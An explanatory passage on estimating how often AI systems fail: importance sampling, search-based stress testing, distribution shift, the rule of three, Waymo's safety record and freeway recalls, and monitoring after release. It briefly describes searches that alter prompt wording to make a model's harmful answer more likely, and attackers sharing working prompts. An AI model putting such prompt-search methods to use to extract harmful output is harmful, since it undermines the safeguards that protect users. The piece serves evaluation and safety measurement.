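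Importance sampling can measure a known weakness with few tests, but the estimate for the whole service can still be badly wrong if the developer has missed another. If 500 tests of ordinary requests produce no failures, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% on those requests, which is 60 times the estimate for the whole service. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

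It also requires the probabilities P(x) and S(x), or at least their ratio. The developer in the example needs only the share of mixed requests, which they can get from past traffic. But nobody knows the probability that a user will type one exact prompt. The probability of a particular answer to a given prompt is much easier to get, because the model calculates it. Jones and colleagues suggest applying importance sampling to answers, to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer attempts.

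### Searching for a failure

Search-based stress testing uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. The software starts with some inputs, scores how close the model came to failing on each, then changes the highest-scoring ones and tests again. In a driving simulator, it might move a parked van a little at a time until a car detects a pedestrian too late. With a language model, it might replace words in a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely.

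A search can find failures that random testing would almost never reach, but it doesn't show how often they happen. If 40 of the 1,000 inputs it tries cause failures, that 4% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the search was designed to find failures and nobody knows how often users would send those inputs. Jones and colleagues point out that searches can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss real ones by changing the wrong part of the input or getting stuck. A search that finds no failures therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

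Pan and colleagues compare stress tests of AI systems with accelerated testing in engineering, which uses harsher conditions to provoke rare, severe failures. An engineer who heats a component to make it fail sooner can often use a known relationship between temperature and lifetime to estimate how long it would last in normal use. There is no similar relationship for estimating how often a model would fail in normal use from its failures on distorted prompts.

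A developer can still estimate a failure rate by combining search with random sampling. Once a search has found a failure, the developer can work out what kind of input causes it, test the model on a fresh random sample of that kind, and multiply the sample's failure rate by the share of such inputs in real use.

### When future inputs differ from the tests

All these rates and bounds assume that future inputs will come from the distribution the developer sampled, or from the one used to calculate the weights. If that distribution shifts, a bound that was correct may no longer hold.

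Suppose a medical model fails on every question about a certain new drug, and one question in a million concerns that drug. A test with 300,000 random questions has a 74% chance of including none of them. If the model passes the whole test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate, and the true rate of 1 in a million is within it. If the drug then becomes popular and accounts for 1% of questions, the failure rate rises to 1%, which is 1,000 times the bound.

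A bound on the failure rate can be adjusted for a limited shift in inputs. If no input becomes more than k times as common, and the right answers stay the same, the failure rate can't rise more than k-fold. With k = 10, a bound of 1 in 100,000 becomes 1 in 10,000. In the drug example k is 10,000, so the adjusted bound is 10%, which is valid but too loose to be much use. The method can't cover inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, because no value of k is large enough to account for them.

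Attackers cause a particularly harmful kind of shift because they choose inputs according to how the model responds. Someone who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, which makes a rare input common. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts under this kind of shift. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release. Such test sets are more realistic but can't include what users will do later.

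### Driverless cars on streets and freeways

Driverless cars are a useful example, even though they are not general multi-task models, because their operators record how far the cars drive as well as what goes wrong. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI incidents rarely include the amount of use, such as miles, hours or tool calls, which is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

In September 2026, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Alphabet, published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver. It reported 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers in the same areas. The 82% is an average, and the reduction varied by crash type and city. It was 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions, and 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles.

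On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). In a separate incident, one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to operate on city streets.

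Waymo's good crash record is consistent with the freeway incidents because it doesn't cover them. The company's comparison counts only crashes and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles to compare statistically. The cars that entered the closure were on a freeway and hit nothing, so either criterion would exclude them. More miles on city streets would make the estimate for those streets more precise, but wouldn't bound the failure rate at freeway closures.

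The lack of injuries at the closure isn't very reassuring either. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work with only three trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of injury per entry. Even that bound assumes the trials were independent, but these cars entered the same closure on the same day.

Cars with the same software can also share the same weakness. Waymo filed two recalls in November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

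Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Human drivers in the comparison have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version judged on its own miles would have to drive about 3/0.21 = 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so they could do this within weeks, but another update might arrive first.

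### What monitoring after release can add

Monitoring a system in use can reveal failures too rare for a test set because it covers far more inputs than testing does. The inputs are also real, and include new kinds that nobody thought to test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming prompts, which could warn the developer before a bad output occurs and let them update the forecast as use changes.

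Monitoring can't prevent the first failure, though, and it counts only the failures that people notice. If 10 million uses produce 20 complaints, the reported rate is 2 in a million. If users complain about only one failure in 50, the true rate is 100 in a million. A car in a closed lane is fairly easy to notice, but a patient with a missed diagnosis may never find out. Experts can check a random sample of outputs to estimate the missing failures, but the rule of three applies to that sample too.

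A developer may also be unable to fix a failure it has noticed. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) describes an earlier recall after 13 construction-zone incidents in April and May. Waymo took the cars off freeways, made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The California regulator found that cars still entered construction zones after the changes.

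US safety investigators want to know whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The rule of three can help estimate how long to wait before concluding that a fix has helped. Thirteen incidents in two months is about one every five days, so an unchanged system would have about three incidents in two weeks and only a 5% chance of having none. Two weeks without an incident would therefore be good evidence that the rate had fallen, though not to zero, if the cars drove as much on freeways and met as many closures as before. However, one closure can catch several cars, so incidents come in clusters with longer gaps between them,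 which makes two weeks without an incident more likely by chance than the 5% figure implies. In late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes and was testing its cars on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.
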